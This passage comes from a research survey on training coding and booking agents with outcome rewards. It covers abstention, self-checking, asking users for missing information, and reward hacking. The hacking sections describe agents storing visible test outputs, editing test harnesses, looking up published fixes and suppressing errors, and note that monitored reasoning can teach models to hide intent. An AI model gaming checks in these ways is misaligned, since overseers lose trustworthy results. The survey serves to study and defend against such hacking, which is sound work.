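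To discourage agents from persisting at impossible tasks, the verifier can accept a refusal on those tasks. Suppose an agent can't tell which tasks are possible, and it can solve 30% of the possible ones. If it always refuses, it passes only the impossible tasks, while if it always tries, it passes 30% of the possible ones. Refusing earns more once more than about 23% of the tasks are impossible, because at that point trying passes 30% of the remaining 77%, which is also about 23% of the total. Someone must label the impossible tasks correctly, and including too many of these tasks would teach the agent to give up on tasks it could solve.

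Booking tasks with a forbidden refund reward agents for refusing it, but this does not guarantee that agents will judge well when to hand a problem to someone else. Zhao and colleagues found that their agents transferred customers to a human less often as training progressed. They suggest that the agents were relying less on tools that contributed little to success. The agents may also have kept trying when a transfer was appropriate, and the number of transfers alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

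Abdelaziz and colleagues trained abstention directly. In 1,122 of their examples the right response was to call no tool, and the agent earned 1 for making no call and 0 for making any. They then tested their models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which includes tasks where a function the agent needs is missing. Zhao and colleagues used the same benchmark, but their reward had no separate score for abstention. The table compares the changes in each set of models, measured for Zhao's from the end of imitation:

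| Model | Change on ordinary tasks | Change when a function is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 14B | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 32B | +7.0 | −1.0 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | +12.0 | +15.0 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, Granite-4.1-8B | −1.5 | +6.5 |

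Reinforcement learning on bookings improved ordinary tool use in the two larger models but barely changed their scores on tasks with a missing function. Three of the four models trained on abstention improved clearly on those tasks, including Granite, which got slightly worse at ordinary ones. This fits the prediction that agents learn to abstain when they are rewarded for it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects used different models and data, and Abdelaziz and colleagues also included 1,500 examples in which the agent should ask for clarification. A controlled test would train the same model twice on the same impossible tasks and accept refusals in only one run.

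## Checking work, and satisfying the checker without doing the task

An agent also has to decide when its work is finished. Checking is anything the agent does to find out whether its result is right before it ends the attempt. A coding agent can reproduce the bug before editing anything, run the project's existing tests afterward, or write new tests. A booking agent can look up the reservation it changed and compare the date, fare and passenger with the customer's request.

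An outcome reward favors these steps only through the mistakes they catch. Suppose the agent's first version is right with probability q. If it is wrong, a check exposes the mistake with probability d, and the agent then repairs it with probability f. If it is right, the check misleads the agent into breaking it with probability e. Checking then changes the pass rate by:

(1 − q) × d × f − q × e

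With q = 0.5, d = 0.6, f = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the pass rate rises by 12.5 points. With q = 0.9 and the other values unchanged, it falls by 1.5 points, because the agent has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct work to spoil. So an outcome reward can teach an agent to check its work if its first versions are often wrong and its checks are reliable.

Hidden tests encourage broad checks because the agent doesn't know which cases will be tested. For the date bug, a careful agent would try adding one year to 29 February, then four years, then a year to an ordinary date. If the agent can run the deciding tests itself, its best strategy is to run them until they pass, because the reward depends only on those tests. It could then stop even if its function still got the four-year case wrong.

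Booking agents may also find a mistake too late. A coding agent can undo a bad edit without leaving a trace, but an airline agent that books the wrong date, notices, cancels and books again may leave a canceled reservation in the database. The database would then fail a comparison with a single target state. The reward therefore gives the agent more reason to compare the details before booking than to read them back afterward. Modecrua and colleagues found almost no difference in lookups between passing and failing airline attempts, but this doesn't settle whether reading back helps, because the result combines all kinds of lookup.

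### Whether an agent's own tests help

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines attempts at SWE-bench Verified and reports that several strong models commonly write many tests. Some of these tests contain assertions, which fail if a value differs from the expected one, and others print values for the agent to judge. Either kind can reveal an edge case or help locate a fault, but if the agent expects the wrong value, it may make the wrong repair.

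*ExecCritic* (2026) measures how much generated tests help when an agent uses their results to revise its fix. For comparison, the agent also received feedback from the benchmark's own tests of the required fix, which it would not normally see.

| Agent and benchmark | No added feedback | Its own model's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | same | 89.7% |
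| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | same | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

Compared with using no tests, the Qwen agent did worse with its own tests and better with GPT-5.6's. Telling an agent to test more can therefore hurt if its tests are poor. On SWE-bench Pro, even GPT-5.6's tests added only 0.7 points. They tend to focus on one behavior from the issue and can miss others that the fix needs. The benchmark's own tests added more, but some of that gain may also come from requirements missing from the issue, since OpenAI considers about 30% of Pro's public tasks broken.

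An agent that reviews its own patch may repeat its original mistake. An agent that assumes 29 February plus one year should give 1 March will probably write a test that expects 1 March. Mohsin and colleagues had an agent review its submitted patch up to three times, running tests and revising the code as needed. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews left the code unchanged, and the agent solved 36.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Making independent new attempts instead solved 44.2% in fewer steps.

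Their best procedure ran each reproduction of the bug on the code with and without the patch. A reproduction that passed both times earned no credit, because it couldn't detect the bug. With this check and a search across different files and approaches, the agent solved 52.8% of the problems. Eight ordinary attempts per problem solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. The procedure changed the search as well as the tests, so the gain does not come from better checking alone.

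### What training on pass or fail does to these tests

The same researchers ran the most direct experiment on whether an outcome reward teaches a model to check its work. They trained copies of one 30-billion-parameter model on the same issues with different rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the model already ran tests after its fix in 93% of attempts at the held-out problems, so training could do little to make testing more frequent. The researchers instead examined whether the tests got better at distinguishing correct fixes from incorrect ones.

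| Reward in reinforcement learning | Problems solved on the first attempt | Accepted repairs that were right | Wrong repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% | 73.0% |
| Correct patch only | 39.6% | 28.5% | 78.0% |
| Correct patch and test quality | 40.7% | 38.4% | not reported |
| The same, with credit for individual assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% | 87.4% |

When rewarded only for correct patches, the agent solved more problems, but its tests improved only slightly. The patches they accepted were correct 28.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. The tests improved more at rejecting wrong patches, by 5 points, but this was only about a third of the improvement under the full reward, which also rewarded checking directly.

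The added reward works by giving the agent's test some wrong code to catch. The software that runs the attempt makes faulty variants of the patch, for example by changing a boundary value or reversing a condition, and adds failed patches from other attempts at the same issue. The test then earns:

share of wrong versions detected + 0.5 if it detects all of them + h

Here h is −0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own patch when that patch is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects a correct patch, and 0 otherwise. A test that catches six of eight wrong versions and accepts a correct patch would score 0.75. A correct patch earns 3. The other terms together vary by at most 2.6, so an attempt with a wrong patch can never outscore one with a correct patch.

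The median test contained no assertions before training and 11 after, and it also became shorter. To see whether these tests helped, Mohsin and colleagues kept the original model's repairs and replaced only its tests with the trained model's. The share of problems solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. The trained model's tests were less reliable on unfamiliar mistakes, rejecting 91% of faulty variants of the kinds used in training but only 74% of wrong repairs from other models.

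Xiaomi also rewards checking directly, on a subset of coding tasks with high pass rates. One agent compares several earlier attempts at a task and writes criteria for good code and good working habits, including whether the coding agent checked the effects of its changes. The reward is the test result multiplied by separate scores for code and behavior. A failing attempt therefore gets 0 however carefully the coding agent checked it, and a behavior score of 0.5 halves the reward for a passing attempt.

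### When the agent can see the tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a program that passes its visible tests can still get wrong. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent must write a whole program. The smallest is a JSON parser, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code, and an average of 59 visible tests to run as it works.

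The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. The gap is:

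Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out results under three ways of organizing its repeated attempts. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Gaps also grew with code size, by about 27 points at the 90th percentile for every tenfold increase, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

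An earlier experiment by the same team measured, for individual models, how often an agent improved its score on a visible measure but not on a more realistic private one. In the kernel tasks, the visible measure was the speed of one small GPU program, and the private one was the speed of a full training job that used it. The algorithm tasks scored solutions on a few public cases and then on the full private set.

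| Model | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The ranking reverses between the two kinds of task. The algorithm set has only ten tasks, and its results varied a lot between trials, so the right-hand column is a weak basis for comparing models.

Zhao and colleagues call all such gaps reward hacking, but the term covers different failures. In one attempt at a C compiler, the agent stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs instead of writing a compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. In an attempt at the database, the agent wrote working code for each feature but no shared way for the features to exchange information. It passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones. Nothing in the second program suggests an attempt to cheat,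 and deliberate exploits were rare in the team's review.

Some gaps may also reflect the difficulty of combining features. When the researchers added tests of feature combinations to the visible set, the database gap shrank from 35 points to 9. But the compiler gap grew by 25 points, and several other gaps hardly changed. A program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the held-out score.

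The compiler attempt is the clearest example of what happens when work is selected by its visible score. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program discarded it in favor of the stored answers, which scored higher. The run involved no training, but a reward based on the same visible tests would have reinforced the same choice.

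In the earlier experiment, asking the agent to review its own progress for signs of hacking after each improvement in the visible score lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm tasks.

### Shortcuts around hidden tests

Hidden tests stop an agent from fitting its code to the exact cases that decide the reward, but other shortcuts may remain. Most training tasks use bugs that the maintainers of public projects fixed long ago, so an agent may be able to find the published fix. It might also alter the software that runs the tests, or fit its code to the tests it can see.

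The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer examine a Qwen-Turbo model's training attempts to find out how common such behavior is. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often each behavior appeared and how often the attempts showing it passed. The overall pass rate was 59.99%.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
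| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Altering the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. It takes the low pass rates for most of these behaviors as a sign that the precautions had made the behaviors less rewarding. Retrieving a solution was still associated with a pass rate 12 points above the average.

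These pooled figures are weak evidence about what training reinforced, because agents may turn to the visible tests mostly on hard problems. But if the same differences held within each task, training would discourage fitting to visible tests and encourage retrieval.

A behavior with a low pass rate can still earn the reward often. Thirty percent of attempts fitted the code to visible tests, and about half of those attempts passed, making up roughly a quarter of all successes.

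### Penalizing the route

The Qwen Team responded with a behavior monitor, which compares an attempt's commands, network connections, opened and edited files, and final patch with a list of suspicious patterns. When it finds a match, it penalizes tokens in the attempt. Because this process penalty takes into account how the agent reached its result, two attempts that leave the same patch can now receive different rewards, and training can favor one method over the other.

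The list grows during training, since a fixed list would become outdated as the model found new shortcuts. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of recent attempts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that recurs.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor. A pass counts as hacked if the monitor flags it and clean otherwise. The ordinary pass rate is the sum of the clean and hacked rates. Each cell shows the result for training without the monitor, then with it.

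| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

With the monitor, the ordinary pass rate was almost 8 points lower on average, so a developer who looked only at that number would have preferred the model that took more shortcuts. The training curves show that without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while more of the passes depended on shortcuts, and that the clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training. This is much stronger evidence that an outcome reward can teach shortcuts than the table of behaviors is, because it follows a model through training and compares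 it with a monitored run.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor both helps train the model and determines which passes are clean. The penalty gives the model an incentive to find shortcuts that match no pattern, and these count as clean passes. The figures may also understate the unmonitored model's ability, because its flagged passes count as failures even if it could have solved some of those problems honestly. Some of the 20-point rise in clean passes may therefore reflect fewer shortcuts rather than better repair skills.

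A more independent test would be to run both models in environments where the known shortcuts can't work and compare their ordinary pass rates. The team came closer to this in another experiment, where agents built whole repositories with network access disabled.

### Xiaomi's defenses

Xiaomi saw its MiMo models take similar shortcuts in early experiments, usually by getting a published fix from outside the assigned copy of the repository. A programmer might reasonably do this at work, but in training it lets the model earn the reward without practicing the repair the task is meant to teach.

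Xiaomi tried to prevent this before reinforcement learning began. It collected cases in which MiMo had taken a shortcut, had the model reconsider the faulty reasoning and continue properly, and trained it on the corrected versions. It also cleaned the environments, removing later project history and leftover files that could reveal the solution, and isolated them from the network. A separate agent then searched for remaining weaknesses and found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training. The cleaning and searching continued until the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

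During training, Xiaomi audits samples of attempts and uses the findings to improve the environments. On most coding tasks, an online grader also checks for evidence that a passing attempt depended on an outside or leaked answer. If it confirms this, it sets the attempt's reward to 0 and recalculates the group's advantages. Like Cursor, Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so before any adjustment for quality, each pass in a group of eight with two passes would have an advantage of +0.75. If one of them depended on a leaked answer, its advantage would fall to −0.125 and the other's would rise to +0.875.

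Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of logged attempts throughout training. Like the Qwen Team's clean pass rate, this figure depends on what the developer's own system can detect. The true share may be higher, because the grader acts only on confirmed cases. Each update uses about 25,000 attempts, so a rate of 2% across all of them would mean about 500 hacked attempts per update. Xiaomi also doesn't separate the effects of its defenses.

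Agents can still cater to the tests when they have no access to published answers. Xiaomi audited models trained with and without online grading. The models trained without it increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation, and added code for situations the task didn't mention. Even if the user never asked for these changes, they can raise the agent's chance of passing hidden tests.

### Whether the habit spreads

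Reward hacking matters more if a model that learns it on coding tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave copies of the model character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of rules. One rule was never to game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to train the original model and two character-trained versions on coding tasks that could be hacked.

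Hacking was measured on tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass these tests only by exploiting them or writing special cases for them, so a higher pass rate means more hacking. On one set of tasks, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Questions about the rules, with rewards for good answers, made up about a quarter of some training steps but did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks.

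The rules had some lasting effect outside coding. After the same coding training, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model on short written tasks with an obvious way to game the score.

Khursheed and colleagues found only a slight increase in other kinds of misbehavior. All the models they trained this way took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplace scenarios, while extreme misalignment stayed near zero. One character-trained model also lied more often on a test of honesty. But training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks had a similar effect, so learning to hack may not have been the cause.

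Other studies disagree about whether learning to hack rewards leads to wider misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, whose title links the two. They also cite a 2026 study that found such misalignment even in models first trained on documents that described hacking as acceptable. A third study, from which they took their coding environments, reports hacking without extreme misalignment when reinforcement learning is the only training involved. The way a model learns to hack may therefore affect whether it becomes misaligned more widely, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

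Their own result comes from one fairly small model, with a single character-training run for each set of rules. In addition, every coding environment in the hacking experiment was exploitable, whereas a developer's training set would normally mix exploitable tasks with sound ones.

Character training may also make hacking harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues had three Claude models review the attempts for hacks. On a set of repository tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to recognize. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch more, but Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training against such a monitor teaches models to hide their intent. The Qwen Team's monitor avoids part of this problem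 by checking commands, files and network connections, which an agent can't conceal just by writing different reasoning.

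## Asking the user for missing information

An airline agent's rebooking tool requires a reservation code, so if the customer hasn't given one, the agent can see what is missing and ask for it. Customer service tasks like those in τ-bench provide plenty of practice at this. The simulated user knows every detail of the request and supplies whatever the agent asks for. The agent can't reach the right final state without the code, so a pass/fail reward reinforces collecting such details.

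Missing information is harder to notice when no field is blank. Suppose an issue requires a parser to return a fallback value when it fails, but doesn't give the value. The agent may discover this only after reading much of the code, and it can then write any value without causing an error. Other requirements have two reasonable meanings or contradict each other. The agent has to notice the problem mid-task and judge that neither the code nor common sense can resolve it, and fully specified coding tasks don't require it to do either.

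### How HiL-Bench measures asking

In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI introduced HiL-Bench to measure this second skill. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro and half from BIRD, in which an agent turns a plain-language question into a database query in SQL. Annotators removed or obscured information until each task had three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, as when a question asks for "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictory, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

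Each missing piece of information has one correct value, which the agent can't guess or find in the task's files. A default such as port 8080 doesn't qualify because an experienced developer could guess it. The team required that the pass rate be at most 5% without asking, and that at least one model come close to 90% when it had all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human()`. A language model compares each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets only one answer. Agents have to start work before most gaps become visible. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

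The benchmark's main measure of asking is Ask-F1:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks three questions about a task with four gaps, and two of the questions each resolve a gap, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.5 and its Ask-F1 is 0.57. Asking dozens of questions does not raise Ask-F1 much. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is 0.145.

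The next table shows task success as pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Some of these figures differ slightly from those in the paper's running text.

| Model and task type | Pass@3 with full information | Pass@3 when it must decide to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
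| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

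Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks with full information but only 9.4% when it had to decide whether to ask for missing information. The drop is this large partly because the agent must fill every gap in the information to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps has about a 14% chance of filling all four in one attempt, and about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The latter is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% success rate on SQL tasks, which have four gaps on average.

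GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.5 questions per software task, and a little over half were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, but only about a quarter were relevant. In 8 of 20 SQL failures that a language model judge attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, Claude had evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it even though `ask_human()` was available.

### Newer models and stronger instructions

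In the paper's later results, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its recall on these tasks was 55%, about twice that of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%, and Kimi K2.6 solved none because it resolved only 14% of the gaps, although more than half of its questions were relevant.

Recent models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale AI's Scale Labs leaderboard with 79.67, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. In an earlier version of the ranking, on the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 27.67. Those earlier scores match pass@3 across both kinds of task, so the new ones probably use the same measure. If so, Muse Wonder does about as well when it has to ask as Claude Opus 4.6 did with full information. The paper's conclusion that no frontier model asks well enough is therefore out of date.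 The scores don't show how developers achieved the improvement, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so some models may have trained on them or similar ones.

The software around a model and the instructions it receives also affect how often it asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding programs. With its default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 averaged 0.5 questions and reached a pass@3 of 7%. When the researchers added a tool for asking and told the agent it would fail the task unless it asked, it averaged 4.7 questions and its pass@3 rose to 53%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15% with the best customization they found.

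GPT-5.5 had the same weights in both Codex runs, so it could already ask useful questions but seldom did. Some of the default programs strongly discourage questions once the agent has started to implement a change. Requiring the agent to ask questions suits HiL-Bench, where every task is missing at least three pieces of information. The benchmark penalizes irrelevant questions, but it has no tasks where nothing is missing and the agent should ask nothing.

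### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one it had already resolved. At the end, it earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. An agent that used four questions to resolve all four gaps in a task would therefore earn 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2.

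On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, training improved the precision and recall of the agent's questions and its pass@3. The model trained on SQL tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. With 30 tasks per set, one more solved task raises the score by 3.3 points, so the results are stronger evidence of an improvement than of its size.

The reward contains no term for solving the task, so an agent could find every gap, write no code and still earn 2.2. The higher pass@3 is more informative because training did not optimize it directly. The agent evidently used at least some of the answers it received.

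A model can also ask many poor questions under this reward and still earn a positive total. In a task with four gaps, each relevant question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final coverage reward, or 0.55 in total, while an irrelevant one loses 0.1. Asking a question has a positive expected reward if the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15%. This helps a model that rarely asks to start exploring, but a developer might want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions later in training.

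### Whether the fault lies in the reward or the tasks

Trinh and colleagues argue that current benchmarks and training methods encourage agents to guess, because a lucky guess scores as well as asking the user. But over many attempts, an outcome reward can still favor asking, as in the earlier example of the customer with four Denver flights.

HiL-Bench's design supports this objection. If an agent that asks about everything passes 60% of the time and one that guesses passes at most 5%, the gap is at least 55 points. Training on the hidden tests alone would strongly reinforce asking whenever some attempts in a group asked all the right questions and passed. Asking has no such advantage in ordinary coding tasks, where the instructions are complete and there is no one to ask. This is a problem with the tasks, and basing the reward on a different check of the final code would not fix it.

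Rewarding questions directly is still useful because the shaped reward gives credit for each gap resolved, so training can begin before the agent can complete a task. At 35% recall, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on software tasks, an agent would resolve all four gaps in about 1.5% of attempts. Even if it made no other mistakes, a group of eight attempts would contain a success only about 11% of the time. With only an outcome reward, in the other 89% of groups, an attempt that resolved three gaps would get the same zero as one that resolved none.

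Rare success is a separate problem from failing to distinguish guesses from questions, and it has other solutions. A developer could start with tasks that are each missing only one requirement, or write a separate test for each missing requirement and reward the fraction of tests passed. Trinh and colleagues did not train a version on task success alone for comparison.

### An experiment with both kinds of reward

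The closest direct comparison comes from question answering. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019. The model can answer immediately or first ask the simulated user up to three questions. The outcome reward is the word overlap between its final answer and the correct one.

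They then added two other rewards. One compares the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply, so a question earns more if the reply is informative. The other uses a label that marks each query as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear query.

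| Reward | Asks when the query is ambiguous | Asks when the query is clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Outcome and informative replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Outcome and asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The outcome reward taught some selective asking, but far less than the added rewards did. The model trained on it alone went from never asking to asking more often about ambiguous queries than clear ones. The model that asked most also had the highest answer score, so asking probably increased the outcome reward too, and the model trained only on that reward didn't learn to take advantage of this within 300 updates.

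The model's initial behavior explains much of this. It never asked questions before reinforcement learning, and only 16% of the queries were ambiguous. If it asked in 1% of its training attempts, for example, about 95% of groups of five would contain no question. The training method also penalizes drift from the starting model, which discourages asking because that model never does it. A guess between two years can also be right about half the time, whereas guessing is almost useless in HiL-Bench. The outcome reward might therefore work better on tasks like those in HiL-Bench, provided the model already asks sometimes and succeeds often enough.

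These results come from one training run per reward and concern short exchanges about tables. Li and colleagues also needed a label for every query, and real requests don't come with labels. Still, they compared training runs with different rewards, not just finished models.

Other projects reward the questions themselves. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards the quality of clarifying questions rather than task success, and reports higher task success with shorter dialogues. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a small model that asks questions on an agent's behalf. Training it to ask informative questions raised success from 16.5% to 18.3% on shop tasks and from 13.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks.

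### How much the answers help

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much coding agents gain from talking to a user. GPT-4o shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code samples. Agents received the full issue, the short version with nobody to ask, or the short version with a simulated user who knew the full issue.

Interaction improved success by up to 74% relative to working from the short issue alone, so an agent that solved 20% of the short issues without interaction could solve about 35% with it. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own full-issue rate.

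The instructions in this experiment required agents to interact, so the gain measures how useful the answers are, not how well agents decide to ask. Agents didn't interact without an explicit prompt. In a separate test of whether they could tell short issues from complete ones, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

The simulated user could also name the files that needed changes, which the agent could in principle find without help. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues on which it obtained this information and 37.9% of the others. Issues vary in difficulty, so the file names may not explain the whole gap. Still, some of the benefit of interaction may come from the simulated user knowing more than a real one would.

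Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for file names it had already been given. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say it was following a fixed routine for SWE-bench issues. A model might learn such a routine by training on tasks where nobody can answer its questions, but testing the finished model can't show whether that was the cause.

### The cost of asking too much

A pass/fail reward doesn't account for the user's time. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a customer wants an aisle seat, and the verifier checks the seat. Asking raises the pass rate from 95% to nearly 100%, so the agent earns more reward on average by asking every time, although 19 of 20 customers would have received the right seat anyway. A simulated user answers without getting annoyed or leaving, so the only drawback for the agent is using up a turn, which matters if it might reach the turn limit.

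A developer could subtract 0.1 from the reward for each question. The agent would then do better by booking the aisle seat without asking, since asking raises the expected reward by only 0.05, but it would still ask if it had to choose between two equally likely flights. The right penalty depends on the task. An extra question before buying a $1,000 ticket is a small burden, while a question about every variable name would make using a coding agent slower than writing the code by hand.

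Asking too many questions can also make the result worse. When Li and colleagues instructed an untrained model to ask a question before every answer, its score fell from 0.312 to 0.177. Their best trained model still asked about 26% of clear queries. Clear queries are much more common than ambiguous ones, so if 16% of the test queries were ambiguous, about three in five of the model's questions were unnecessary. The model's reward helps explain this, because its added penalties and bonuses favor asking whenever the chance that a query is ambiguous exceeds one in three.

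In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested whether a model can get the same benefit from fewer questions on coding tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to read an incomplete issue and send all its questions to a simulated user at once. A separate agent then wrote the fix. CLARITI's reward combined four scores, which measured whether the issue left the questions unanswered, whether they were specific and not repetitive, whether the user could answer them, and whether they asked for useful information. Error messages received the greatest weight because their absence was most strongly associated with failure.

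| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | none |

CLARITI resolved about as many issues as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, and it recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It resolved only three more of the 250 test issues than GPT-5, which is too small a difference to show that its questions led to better fixes. In a separate analysis of questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, success leveled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of questions the user could answer fell.

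The researchers believe that unanswerable questions hurt the coding agent by filling its context with useless text. When they removed the score for answerability from training, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano's questions led to better results with a similar share of answerable ones. Something else about the questions from the model trained without that score must have contributed to the drop.

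Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered using task success as the reward but judged it computationally intractable, since every set of questions would require a full coding attempt. The coding projects described earlier already run thousands of full attempts per update, so the approach is feasible with enough compute. If the same agent asks the questions and writes the code, its coding attempt already produces the outcome reward, so learning from its questions requires no extra run.

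### When the user doesn't know the answer

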